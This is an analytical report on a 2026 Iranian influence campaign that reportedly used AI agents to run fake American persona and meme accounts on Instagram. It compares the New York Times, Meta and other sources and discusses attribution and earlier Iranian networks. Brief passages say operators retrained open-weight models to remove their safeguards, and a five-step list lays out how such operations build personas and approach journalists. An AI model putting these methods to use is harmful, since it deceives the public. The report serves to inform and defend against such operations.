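# Iran's AI-agent influence campaign on US social media, reported in September 2026

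## What did the New York Times report?

On September 18, 2026, the New York Times reported that Iran, China and two Israeli companies had used artificial intelligence to run networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, with little human involvement. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) is based on accounts from US officials and security researchers who knew of the campaigns. Propagandists had long used AI to write misleading text and make convincing pictures. In these campaigns, the sources said, AI programs also opened the accounts, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages. The officials and researchers called the Iranian campaign, which was aimed at Americans, especially concerning, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a shortened reprint of the article.

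The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Washington and Tehran later agreed to a ceasefire and both declared victory, PBS reported in *Pro-Iran groups deploy AI to troll Trump, influence the war narrative*. Low-level conflict continued. By then, pro-Iran groups were fighting what one analyst called a "meme war" against President Donald Trump, and analysts traced their grasp of American politics to a decades-old Iranian government propaganda program. Recorded Future, a company that tracks security threats, judged in *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* that AI had "almost certainly" sped up Iran's production of propaganda. The US midterm elections, which decide control of Congress, were due on November 3, and some officials told the Times they feared similar campaigns against American voters before then. The reprint does not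 tie the Iranian accounts to a particular race or mention the war. In mid-October, Drozdiak (2026) described much the same concern about AI and the midterms in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, and added that it was unclear whether anyone was yet acting on it.

### The terms

An influence operation is an organized effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. If an Iranian embassy posts a meme under its own name, that is ordinary propaganda, but the same meme posted by someone in Iran posing as a nurse in Chicago is part of an influence operation. The nurse is a persona, the invented name, photo, job and home city that a fake account presents. The operator is the person who runs the accounts or the software that controls them.

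Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, prefers the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior", and its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has a chapter on it. The term covers networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people about who they are, even if they share only accurate news.

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions in other software to reach a goal. Code around the model turns its output into a click, a typed line or a command, then feeds the result back to the model, which picks the next action. With a chatbot, the output goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. People use the word "agent" both for programs that run for a long time unwatched and for those in which a person approves every step, so the word alone doesn't establish how autonomous a campaign was.

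The model inside the agent may be closed or open-weight. A closed model is available only through its maker's service, where the maker can see how people use it and block them. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The press, including the Times, often calls such models "open-source".

Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. The maker of a closed model controls both, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it until it stops refusing and leave out the filters. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Times that open models allow a new level of autonomy, partly because no company can shut them down.

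### Claims about all the campaigns

Most of the article's striking statements describe four campaigns as a group: one Iranian, one Chinese and two from Israeli companies. According to Frenkel and colleagues, the people behind the campaigns built agents on Chinese open-weight models. They then deployed hundreds of these agents, which opened networks of fake accounts and quickly filled them with false posts about politics and current events. The sources said this let the campaigns work faster and at a larger scale than people could easily manage, with "minimal human interaction".

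Only the US officials made the broadest claim, that this was one of the first times agents backed by Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating their messaging. This is narrower than the headline's "First-of-Their-Kind" because it allows for earlier cases and concerns only Chinese models. The officials also said that in most of the cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating fake accounts or manipulating discussions, but they did not explain how the operators did this.

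People with knowledge of the campaigns called them crude, but they still caught the attention of US intelligence, large technology companies and security experts. The article also says the campaigns did more than people could easily do. Both can be true if the agents' advantage lay in volume, but the reprint doesn't give a figure for how much any of the campaigns posted, so a reader cannot check the claim about scale.

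Other outlets retold these claims within a day or so, and several of them changed the strength of what the Times had written:

- On the Israeli news site Ynet, Adelson (2026), in *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד* ("Especially Disturbing and Dangerous"), called the campaigns fully autonomous and wrote that they no longer needed a human operator in the background. The same paragraph ends with the milder statement that they ran almost without a human hand.
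- The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), a story from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, went the other way. In it agents handle "nearly the entire process" of a campaign, where the Times had "every stage".
- Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, İran ve İsrail'in yapay zekayla sosyal medyada etki kampanyaları yürüttüğü*, the agency's Turkish version, also has agents in nearly all stages, but turns "one of the first times" into the first time.
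- The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) shifted the meaning of the safeguards. Its version concerns checks that verify users, which sounds like the platforms' defenses. The officials had been talking about limits on the AI model.

Even in the original wording, these claims are hard to apply to Iran. The phrase "most of the cases" means that the operators of at least one campaign may have left the safeguards on, but the article does not identify that campaign. Nobody said how many of the hundreds of agents each campaign used. Accounts also conflict about one of the Israeli campaigns, run by the Tel Aviv company IntelEye. A US official said that its agents had created thousands of accounts. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said, in a passage relayed by The Jerusalem Post, that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given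 them to agents, and that only about 1,000 worked. If Sellek is right, agents did not handle every stage of that campaign, because someone else had opened the accounts. The group description seems to combine details from different campaigns, and each campaign may match only part of it.

The description of the Chinese campaign is even vaguer. According to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary from the Indian business site Moneycontrol, officials said only that the campaign experimented with the same basic approach.

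### Claims about Iran

The reprint *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* gives specifics about Iran only in a four-sentence passage on the campaign and an earlier line about who was responsible.

US intelligence, technology companies and security experts who investigated the accounts concluded that the campaign was state-backed. Analysts usually attach a level of confidence to an attribution, a judgment about who ran an operation, but the reprint includes none. The term "state-backed" is also vague, since it could describe work by government employees or by a private contractor with a government client.

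The campaign targeted Americans. Its fake accounts posed as everyday Americans living in major cities, and they tagged journalists and politicians in comments. Tagging means including someone's username so that the platform notifies them, which can bring an unknown account to the attention of a person with a large audience. The comments spread popular memes and views hostile to the Republican Party. Tens of millions of real Americans also hold anti-Republican opinions. The Times described the posts of the campaigns in general as "false", but it did not use that word for the Iranian posts. The deception that the sources described in the Iranian case was about who was speaking.

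Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts, which were active in the first half of 2026. That period covers about two months before the war and the first months of the war. The article doesn't give more specific dates, so it is impossible to tell whether the war prompted the campaign or the accounts were already running when the war began.

The article's four sentences on Iran are less definite than its opening about what agents did. They describe the accounts as "agent-generated" and "AI-created", which implies that agents set them up, but they don't attribute the memes, comments or tagging to agents. Readers infer that from the article's general claim about every stage. That claim may well be true of Iran, but the four sentences alone don't support it.

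### Who made the claims

The officials asked the Times not to name them because they were not authorized to speak publicly on sensitive issues. This is normal in reporting on intelligence and does not make the account wrong, but readers have no document to check, no agency has publicly confirmed the findings, and readers cannot tell whether a given official saw the evidence or heard about it in a briefing. The officials also worked for a government that had been at war with Iran that year. For the IntelEye campaign, the Times cited two people with knowledge of it. For the Iranian campaign, the reprint refers only to "the people", without a number, and the sentence about nearly 80,000 followers has no attribution.

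Security researchers backed the officials on the main points about Iran: the American audience, the personas, the tagging and the memes. Judging by the article's wording, the researchers did not also say that agents had handled every stage, as the officials did. The two claims that made the story news, that agents handled every stage and that safeguards were disabled, therefore have the narrowest support in the article.

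Among the experts who spoke under their own names, Chan discussed open models in general. In a comment quoted by The Jerusalem Post, Kyle Crichton, a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said he expected agent-led campaigns to become more common and thought that agents could "blend in and look more like a human user". Neither claimed in the published quotations to have examined the Iranian accounts.

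The Times also quoted Meta's August report, which described a "technically significant development" in how bad actors experimented with AI. The remark was about a trend across Meta's platforms and did not confirm the Iranian story. The Times noted that Meta had identified, "without providing details", Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI.

In IntelEye's reply to the Times, Sellek said that the company does not run influence campaigns and that its work had been defensive research. Neither the reprint nor either of Anadolu's accounts includes a comparable response from Iran or China, or mentions whether anyone asked the two governments for comment.

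### What is missing about Iran

Neither *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* nor the summaries from Anadolu and Moneycontrol name the model that Iran used, which is the largest gap in a story about AI. The sources said that all the campaigns used Chinese open-weight models, but the articles tie only one, DeepSeek, to a specific campaign, which was IntelEye's. Without the name of the model Iran used, outsiders cannot check what it could do in early 2026 or how easily someone could have removed its safeguards.

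The number of Iranian accounts is also missing, and some of the coverage is misleading on this point. Moneycontrol's headline refers to agents creating thousands of fake accounts and immediately mentions Iran and China. In the reprint, "thousands" describes accounts only in the passage on IntelEye. Nearly 80,000 followers could be spread across thousands of tiny accounts or a few dozen fairly successful ones, which would be very different operations.

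The same texts do not name the Iranian agency or company responsible. They also reproduce none of the posts, so readers cannot check the description "popular memes" or judge whether the accounts would have fooled anyone.

Meta had publicly described a very similar network three weeks before the article. It consisted of four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts linked to people in Iran, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). About 79,400 accounts followed it on Instagram, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*. The two are probably the same network, because that figure closely matches the Times's "nearly 80,000."

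## Whom did the fake accounts target, and what did they post?

The most detailed public description of the accounts is a case study of fewer than 200 words in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, released on August 27, 2026. It is the last of nine short case studies in the chapter on coordinated inauthentic behavior.

### The accounts that Meta removed

The campaign ran mainly on Instagram, where its 31 accounts had about 79,400 followers in all. Meta counted each follower once, even if they followed several of the accounts, so the accounts averaged at least 2,500 followers each. Meta gave no follower figure for the four Facebook accounts. It also listed no Pages or ad spending, though it did for many of the other networks in the chapter.

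Some of the accounts belonged to personas posing as activists, students and graphic designers who lived in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. These personas ran what Meta called "civic meme accounts". Meta did not define the term, but "civic" presumably means concerned with politics and public affairs, since elsewhere in the chapter Meta used "non-civic" for patriotic ads that a different network had designed to get around Meta's rules on political advertising. Meta did not say how many of the 31 accounts were personas and how many were meme accounts, or how the followers were split between them. The meme accounts probably had most of the followers, since people have more reason to follow memes than a stranger's personal account.

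The operators wanted to reach ordinary Americans through memes, and journalists and politicians by tagging them and sending them private messages. Neither Meta nor the Times named anyone the accounts had contacted or described the accounts' followers. Anti-Republican memes would appeal mainly to people who already disliked the party, so the audience may have leaned left, but that is a guess based on the content.

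### Is this the campaign in the Times?

No source says this. The case for it is that the passage about Iran in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* closely matches Meta's description.

| | The Times | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Period | First half of 2026 | No dates for this network; the report mainly covers actions in the first half of 2026 |
| Audience | Americans | Americans |
| Personas | Everyday Americans in major cities | Activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta |
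| Tagging | Journalists and politicians, in comments | Journalists and politicians, in posts, to propose collaborations |
| Message | Popular memes and anti-Republican views | Memes; American politics, including anti-Republican views; Israel-Palestine; immigration |
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 people | About 79,400 accounts, on Instagram |

The Times's and Meta's descriptions are consistent. The Times said the tagging was in comments and Meta said it was in posts, but people often use "posts" for both. Meta listed more subjects, as one would expect, since it had direct access to the accounts.

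The Times and Meta were probably describing the same campaign. Otherwise, Iran had two networks in about the same six months that posed as Americans in big cities, tagged journalists and politicians, spread anti-Republican memes and gained almost the same number of followers. Major technology companies helped investigate the campaigns the Times described, so Meta would probably have known about a second such network on Instagram, but its report includes only one Iranian network aimed at the United States.

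The Times's details match Meta's closely enough that they may have come from Meta's investigation. The Times described accounts "posing as everyday Americans" in "major cities". Both phrases also appear in Axios's August story on the takedown, though not in Meta's case study. The phrases are common, so the overlap could be chance. But a Meta spokesperson told Axios that the company had shared information about the operation with US law enforcement, which is one way officials could have learned of it. If the details do have a common origin, the case for a single network is stronger, but the Times and Meta do not independently confirm each other on the personas, the memes or the follower count.

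The Times wrote that Meta had identified campaigns "without providing details," which is some evidence against this view. The reporters probably wouldn't have written this if they knew that Meta had published the cities, themes and number of accounts for the campaign they were describing. But they may have meant details of how the campaigns used AI, about which Meta wrote only that some of this network's content was AI-generated.

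In later coverage, neither The Jerusalem Post nor *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* connects the Times's Iranian campaign to Meta's case study. Moneycontrol reported that Meta said it had removed most of the accounts in one operation, but that statement was about IntelEye's operation. The link remains a strong inference until Meta, the Times or a US official confirms it.

#### Other Iranian networks

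Meta's report has two more Iranian networks, which JNS's *Meta removes 35 accounts of Iranian-linked network targeting US users* also mentions. Neither fits.

- One targeted Nigeria and South Africa, as well as Kenya, Ethiopia and Sudan. Its personas included researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates, and Meta found that they promoted anti-Western and pro-Hamas views and opposed African states' normalizing relations with Israel. Its Pages, Group and Instagram accounts had at most about 17,400 followers between them.
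- The other mainly targeted Azerbaijan, with minor activity aimed at Georgia and Armenia. On follower numbers alone it is a plausible candidate, because about 77,200 accounts followed its 96 Instagram accounts, and a reporter could round that to "nearly 80,000" too. But its accounts posed as local Azerbaijani news outlets and criticized Azerbaijan's government. They were not Americans with memes about Republicans.

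A network that Meta announced in March 2026 did target Americans, but it differs in several ways from the campaign that the Times described. According to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026), its accounts posed as journalists, commentators and ordinary people. PolitiFact put its size at 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Facebook Pages. Only about 41,000 accounts followed its Instagram personas, and Meta disrupted it late in 2025, before the period that the Times gave. Its posts concentrated on Israel and US policy in the Middle East, not on the Republican Party.

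#### Did Meta see only part of the network?

Iran's part may have gone well beyond 35 accounts on two platforms, since the campaigns the Times reported, taken together, also used X and TikTok. Iranian operators also tend to use several platforms. The Record reported that the network Meta announced in March had started on X in 2024 and reached Facebook and Instagram only in the summer of 2025. Meta found that the Africa network was also on X, and that the Azerbaijan network was also on TikTok and Telegram.

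Meta mentioned activity on other social platforms in six of its nine case studies, but not in this one. This is weak evidence against a larger network, since Meta evidently looks for such activity and reports it when it can.

The Times's count of "nearly 80,000" followers is of limited use because it may not cover every platform. If it does, the Instagram accounts Meta counted had almost all of those followers, and any accounts elsewhere had only a few hundred. If the Times rounded up Meta's Instagram figure, the count doesn't include followers on X or TikTok.

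Meta wrote that it shares threat indicators for the operations in its report through a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. Other companies and researchers could in principle search their own records for these traces of an operation. None of the news coverage of this network cites a match on another platform.

### How the accounts worked

Meta listed what the operators did but not when, and Axios added that they had sent direct messages. Their method can be arranged into five steps, each building on the one before. How each step helped the operators is partly inference, because Meta said little about motives.

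1. The operators invent a persona, such as a student in Atlanta. This gives the account an obvious reason to care about American politics and an answer for anyone who asks who is behind it. American and Canadian proxies kept the accounts' internet traffic consistent with the story.
2. The persona runs a meme page. Memes contain few words, so a foreign writer has fewer chances to make a revealing mistake. They are also quick to make, especially with AI, and people share them without asking where they came from.
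3. The page gathers followers. These are an audience that the operators can reach whenever they like, and they are also a credential. A page with thousands of followers has something to offer a politician or a news outlet, while a new account has nothing.
4. The accounts tag real journalists and politicians. A tag costs nothing and may put the account in front of someone who would never have found it. If that person replies or shares the post, their own followers see it too.
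5. The operators write privately to propose a collaboration. If someone agrees, the material reaches the public under a name that people already trust, and few readers would wonder about the partner.

Finally, the operators sent direct messages proposing collaborations to high-profile political figures and news outlets, but a Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of the proposals had succeeded. Meta did not explain, either in its report or to Axios, what kind of collaboration the operators wanted. It could have been anything from a joint Instagram post, which appears to the followers of both accounts, to regular contributions to a news site.

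At the March briefing on the earlier Iranian network, David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, said that influence operations "often try to build credibility first", The Record reported. That network mixed political posts with general news and nonpolitical material to make its accounts look less coordinated. Meta found that a network based in France and Spain that promoted Russian interests also took this approach, using patriotic ads to build an audience before it introduced political posts.

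It is less clear how closely the American meme accounts followed this order. Meta wrote that the operators produced and amplified their political content once their "infrastructure" was in place, which suggests a period of preparation. But it had already called the meme accounts "civic", so they may have been political from the start. Meta also did not explain how the accounts gained their followers. In the same chapter, it described an Israeli operation that used clusters of automated accounts to comment on its main accounts and make them look popular, but it reported no such tactic in the Iranian campaign.

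Iranian operators were approaching journalists and officials long before they had AI to help. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Iran*, wrote that people behind an Iranian network had posed as journalists and other figures and tried to contact policymakers, reporters, academics and Iranian dissidents. This approach sometimes works. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a separate Iranian operation it called "Bogus Bylines", which used invented journalists to plant articles. Some of these appeared in US media, according to Langmoen, in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*. An article on a real news site keeps circulating after a platform has deleted the fake account that promoted it. The meme network sought similar exposure but failed to get it.

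### What the accounts posted

Meta said the posts were about American politics, the Israel-Palestine conflict and immigration, but gave almost no detail about their content. The only position it reported was opposition to the Republican Party. Criticism of Israel would fit the record of other Iranian networks, and support for immigrants would fit with attacks on Republicans, but the case study mentions neither. An operator who wanted to provoke arguments could also have posted on both sides, as IntelEye's agents did about Benjamin Netanyahu.

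No example of a post seems to be publicly available. Meta's report includes captioned pictures from several other operations, including comments by the Israeli network's fake accounts and a Russian network's invented expert, but none from this one. Axios, JNS and Combat Antisemitism Movement described the posts in much the same terms as Meta and quoted none of them.

This is partly because Meta's rule concerns false identities, so the company doesn't need to show that any particular meme was false or harmful. The policy is reasonable for a platform, but it leaves the public with little information for judging the posts.

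Some of the memes may have come from people outside the Iranian operation. Meta wrote that the operators "produced and amplified" content, and amplifying usually means spreading what other people have made. The Times's phrase "popular memes" would also fit that. Axios reported that AI generated some of the content the operators did produce, including memes, but neither Meta nor Axios said how much.

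Surprisingly, neither Meta nor the Times lists the war with Iran among the themes, though other Iranian accounts took it up at once. The Jerusalem Post reported on a study of fake English, Scottish and Irish accounts. In the months before the war, these accounts attacked Britain's Labour government and the royal family and promoted Scottish independence and Irish reunification. Twenty-four hours after the fighting began, they were posting Iranian war propaganda. Researchers at Clemson University found at least 62 covert accounts spreading pro-Iranian content on X, Instagram and Bluesky, according to *In an asymmetrical war, Iran seeks an edge with its information war*, an article in The New York Times. The two reports may describe some of the same accounts.

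The British and Irish accounts started out much like the American meme accounts, with fake locals arguing about local politics. The American accounts did not visibly make the same switch, for several possible reasons. Meta gave no date for the takedown, so it may have removed them before the war or in the war's first days. The operators may have judged that open support for Iran would ruin personas that had taken months to build. Some Iranian operators did think this way, since Meta noted that the Azerbaijan network's separate brands avoided "overt pro-Iran framing". It is also possible that the accounts did post about the war and two short summaries left it out. A meme that attacked Trump for bombing Iran could easily have been described as an anti-Republican view.

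## Who in Iran was behind it, and how does it compare with earlier Iranian campaigns?

No public source names the Iranian organization that ran the accounts. In *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, investigators call the campaign state-backed, while Meta wrote only that it had "found links to actors in Iran" and did not mention the Iranian government. They were probably describing the same network. If so, the two statements are compatible, but Meta's is less specific. An actor in Iran could be an officer of the Revolutionary Guard, the elite force that protects Iran's ruling system, or a marketing firm with a government contract. It could also be a few volunteers who dislike Republicans, in which case the campaign would not be state-backed.

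Some coverage of Meta's report tied the campaign more closely to Iran's government than Meta did. Axios called the campaign "Iran-backed", and Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, called the network "Iranian regime-linked". Neither gave evidence of government involvement. Axios had talked to a Meta spokesperson, so its wording may be based on that conversation, but it quoted nobody saying the government was involved.

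### How investigators work out who ran an operation

Investigators usually try to establish which country the operators worked from, which organization they belonged to, and whether a government directed them. Evidence is harder to find for each of these than for the one before it.

#### The country

Technical records are often enough to identify the country. A platform can see which internet addresses, devices and apps an account uses, and operators who hide these for months may still reveal them once. Murray and Linvill (2026), in *From Texas to Tehran*, exposed a network of at least 62 accounts whose personas claimed to live in the Americas or the British Isles. Five of the accounts connected to X through its "Iran Android App", according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), and Instagram's data placed eight of the nine Instagram accounts in Iran. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *How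 Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles*, reported that a fake Briton in the same network began a hashtag with a Farsi character. The person typing was probably switching between keyboards.

The meme network's operators seem to have been more careful. They connected only through American and Canadian proxies or hosting services, so Meta must have had other evidence linking them to Iran, but it did not describe that evidence.

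Behavior alone is weaker evidence. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, identified Bluesky accounts that posted like bots, jumped quickly between topics and linked to Iranian websites. The researchers were confident that the accounts were suspicious, but warned that these habits "do not establish definitive Iranian attribution". Anti-Republican memes are even weaker evidence, because many Americans post them.

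#### The organization

To name an organization, investigators need something that connects the accounts to a body they already know. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *What's Hiding Under the Kilt*, published an unusually complete example. They studied more than 80 X accounts posing as British people, mostly women, and judged that the accounts worked for the Revolutionary Guard. Their main argument ran as follows:

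1. Microsoft had identified several fake news sites as Iranian. Three of them shared an internet address with another site, notourwar.com, which had been built with the same version of the same software and the same add-ons.
2. On November 16, 2023, notourwar.com published an apparently invented story about American officers at a naval base in Crete who were disillusioned by US help for Israel in Gaza. Three days later the fake Britons began promoting the story with hashtags that nobody outside their network used.
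3. On November 20, a site called IUVM Press republished the story word for word. IUVM stands for the International Union of Virtual Media. It describes its press site as an independent news agency, but in 2020 the US Justice Department seized ten IUVM domains, stating that they were "used by or on behalf of" the Guard.
4. In the summer of 2024 the fake Britons attacked Israeli athletes with the phrase "Olympics with the taste of blood". It had appeared just beforehand on another IUVM site and almost nowhere else.

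The argument is good but indirect. Someone unconnected with IUVM could have copied the story or the phrase, though they would have had to find obscure web pages within days. The link between IUVM and the Guard comes from the Justice Department's finding, not Linvill and Warren's own research. They concluded only that the network was operated "by or on behalf of" the Guard, so a contractor could have run it.

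Outsiders cannot yet try the same thing with the 2026 meme network, because nobody has published its posts. They may be able to later, since Meta says it gives vetted researchers access to formerly public content from the networks it removes. An odd phrase or a recycled picture in the memes could be enough to connect the network to an Iranian organization.

#### Government direction

Identifying the organization behind a campaign does not always reveal who gave the orders. Explosive Media, which makes AI-generated Lego videos mocking Trump, claims to be independent and run by students, but Recorded Future noted that one of its representatives told the BBC the Iranian regime was a "customer". That could mean the regime commissions every video, or that it occasionally buys one the group would have made anyway.

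Evidence that a government directed a campaign usually consists of payments, contracts, internal messages or the names of the people involved, and governments can get it much more easily than platforms can. After hackers stole material from Trump's 2024 presidential campaign, US prosecutors indicted three members of the Revolutionary Guard's cyber forces by name. US intelligence helped investigate the campaigns in the September 2026 article, so the officials may have had similar evidence about Iran, but they didn't describe any.

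There is also some circumstantial evidence of official approval. Iran had shut down most of its internet during the war, and on March 10 a government spokesperson promised connections to "those who can carry our voice further", PolitiFact reported. Anyone who ran American meme accounts from inside Iran that month probably needed permission to be online. But Meta gave no dates for the network's activity, so it may not have been active then, and the operators could also have found a way around the shutdown.

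### Why Meta may have stopped at the country

Meta can act without knowing who employs an operator, because its rule against false identities applies no matter who runs the accounts. It may also have been unable to find out. In its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, published in March 2026, Meta acknowledged that it can see only what happens on its own services. Payments and orders would normally go through other channels. Meta also has reasons to be cautious even when it suspects more than it can prove. A wrong accusation against a government would be embarrassing, and publishing the evidence for a correct one could show the operators what to hide next time.

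Meta names organizations when it thinks it can. In the March report it attributed one network to the Pakistani military's public relations wing and another, "with high confidence", to Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator. In August it named two Russian bodies, the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog. For the Iranian meme network, it named no organization and gave no level of confidence. Meta probably didn't have enough evidence to go further, although it had shared information with law enforcement and could have withheld a name at their request.

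The US government has also become less likely to say publicly who is behind such campaigns. The Trump administration closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which both worked on them. That may be one reason the claim of state backing came from unnamed officials.

### The Iranian bodies tied to earlier operations

Investigators have most often pointed to the Revolutionary Guard. Besides the Clemson networks and the hack of Trump's campaign, the Guard has a large open propaganda effort. Europol, the EU's police agency, announced in May 2026 that it had acted against thousands of Guard-affiliated accounts across 19 countries, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien. One was the Guard's main X account, which had more than 150,000 followers, so the count includes accounts that were open about their affiliation.

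In 2020 Facebook tied Iran's state broadcaster, IRIB, to a network of hundreds of fake accounts, according to The Algemeiner's *Facebook Dismantles Disinformation Network Said to Be Tied to Iran's State Media*. The network dated back to at least 2011 and targeted voters in countries including Britain and the United States. Facebook found "substantial connections" between it and Iranian campaigns the company had already exposed. Investigators can therefore identify who ran a network even after a platform has removed it, by comparing it with others.

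The Ministry of Intelligence and Security could in principle also have been behind the campaign. Recorded Future thought the ministry was probably connected to Ababil of Minab, a hacking persona that claimed an attack on the Los Angeles Metro, but hacking is a different kind of work from running meme pages.

Some familiar names in this field are labels that researchers use to track a set of operators whose employer they may not know, rather than names of organizations. Storm-2035 is the label for an Iranian group behind four websites that posed as American news outlets in 2024. Endless Mayfly is a network of fake websites and personas that Citizen Lab's *Burned After Reading* called "Iran-aligned", a term that leaves open who was in charge.

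The Guard's record makes it a reasonable first guess for who ran the meme network, but there is little other evidence. The Clemson study does not directly connect the two, because its fake Americans were all on X and its nine Instagram accounts posed as people from the British Isles. Meta reported no link between the meme network and any other Iranian network it has removed, though it has counted 41 from the country since it began reporting on them.

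### How the campaign compares with its predecessors

Three earlier cases make useful comparisons. Facebook removed 82 Iranian Pages, Groups and accounts in October 2018 (Gleicher, 2018, *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Iran*). In March 2026, Meta described an Iranian network it had caught early, and Murray and Linvill published a study that covered another.

| | Facebook's 2018 removal | Meta's March 2026 case | Clemson's 2026 study | 2026 meme network |
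|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 30 Pages, 33 Facebook accounts, 3 Groups, 16 Instagram accounts | 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages, 294 Instagram accounts | 47 accounts on X, 9 on Instagram, 5 on Bluesky | 4 Facebook accounts, 31 Instagram accounts |
| Audience | About 1.02 million followers of Pages; over 28,000 on Instagram | About 41,000 followers on Instagram | Thousands of reposts on X | About 79,400 followers on Instagram |
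| Personas | US citizens, a few Britons | Political scientist, women's rights activist, Albanian cartoonist | Latina activists; Scots, English and Irish people, mostly women | Activists, students, graphic designers in US cities |
| Themes | Race, immigration, opposition to the president | Israel, Gaza, US foreign policy | Immigration enforcement, Trump, Scottish independence, then the war | US politics, immigration, Israel-Palestine |
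| Attribution | Iran; no government ties found | Individuals in Iran | Affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard | Actors in Iran (Meta); state-backed (the Times) |

The figures for the Clemson network come from The Jerusalem Post and add up to 61, but the study's abstract gives a minimum of 62.

#### The 2018 removal

The 2018 network is the closest match in subject matter. Its operators posed as Americans, opposed a Republican president, Donald Trump, and posted about immigration. Facebook removed the network less than two weeks before a midterm election. The operators also promoted seven events between February 2016 and June 2018. About these, 110 people expressed interest in at least one, but Facebook could not confirm that any took place.

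The older network's Facebook Pages had almost 13 times as many followers as the meme network had on Instagram, though the comparison is rough because Pages and Instagram accounts attract followers in different ways. On Instagram alone, the older network averaged fewer followers per account (about 1,750) than the meme network (about 2,560).

Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote that the company had found no ties to the Iranian government and couldn't be sure who was responsible. But the accounts overlapped with Iranian ones that Facebook had removed that August. Eight years later, Meta's public attribution of the meme network was about as limited.

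#### The early-stage network

The network in Meta's March report had a more elaborate structure. A small group of "creator" accounts, each with a detailed life story and several AI-generated photos, made the posts. A larger ring of simpler "amplifier" accounts liked, shared and commented on those posts to make them look popular. The network also had a media brand, "Insighted 360".

The creators often reshared posts from well-known pro-Palestinian accounts, added a caption and tagged the author, probably hoping for a repost. The meme network's operators tagged journalists and politicians with a similar aim. Despite its structure, the earlier network got almost no response from real users. Its Instagram accounts averaged about 140 followers, so the meme network attracted nearly twice the following with about a tenth as many accounts.

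After Meta removed the first network late in 2025, its operators quickly came back with cruder accounts. Some joined conversations about protests in Iran. Others were American personas that stayed mostly inactive, and Meta thought these were probably being kept for later use. The meme accounts were apparently active in the first half of 2026, so the same people could have been behind both networks, but there is no direct evidence for this. Meta said it had removed the remaining accounts it could link to the first network. It described several Russian campaigns as returns of earlier ones, but did not describe the meme network that way.

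#### The Clemson network

The Jerusalem Post story about fake Britons and the count of 62 accounts in The New York Times both refer to the Clemson network. On the network's American side, thirteen accounts posted in Spanish as Latina women who supported progressive causes, and some claimed to live in Texas or California. They attacked Trump and the immigration agency ICE, and posted about the protests in Minneapolis after an ICE officer shot Renée Good. Others posed as Venezuelans and Chileans who supported Nicolás Maduro, and the group objected when the United States seized him in January.

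After the accounts switched to war propaganda, they shared footage of Iranian strikes, praised the dead supreme leader Ali Khamenei as a martyr and posted an AI-generated picture of a destroyed American base. Murray told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that real Scottish and Irish people had interacted with the accounts before the switch. Most of the accounts were less than a year old, according to Fox News' *Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts*, although some dated to December 2023.

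Murray and Linvill interpreted the sudden change as a sign that the regime, facing a threat to its survival, had made it a priority to use every account it had, even those whose followers had come for something else. The meme accounts did not visibly change in the same way, which is slight evidence against a shared chain of command, though they may have been gone by then.

The claimed link to the Guard also grew stronger as others repeated it. Murray and Linvill called the accounts "affiliated" with the Guard, while The New York Times wrote that the Guard controlled them. The app and location data reported by the Jerusalem Post point to Iran but not to a particular organization. The attribution to the Guard probably relies on Clemson's 2024 work, since the Jerusalem Post reported that researchers had earlier linked the accounts to campaigns for Scottish independence.

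### What was old and what would be new

Most of what Meta and the Times described about the 2026 campaign had precedents in earlier Iranian campaigns. Iranian operators had posed as Americans and argued about immigration and Trump since at least 2018, and the early-stage network had tried to use real people's audiences. Linvill told PolitiFact in March that Iranian campaigns typically join a particular online community, build influence there and then use it to push an Iranian agenda or divide a rival country. The meme accounts' apparent plan fits that description. Axios also wrote that the tactics "aren't especially novel", though it considered the engagement and follower counts notable.

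If AI agents did the work, as claimed, that would set this campaign apart from earlier ones. Iranian operators had already used AI for profile photos and other images, and some had used chatbots to write. But Linvill said in the same interview that these campaigns create their accounts "by hand", and the Clemson study supports this for one network. According to The Jerusalem Post, the researchers found no sign that a language model had written the posts and noticed mistakes typical of people. Clusters of accounts with similar posting habits suggested that several operators had divided the work among themselves.

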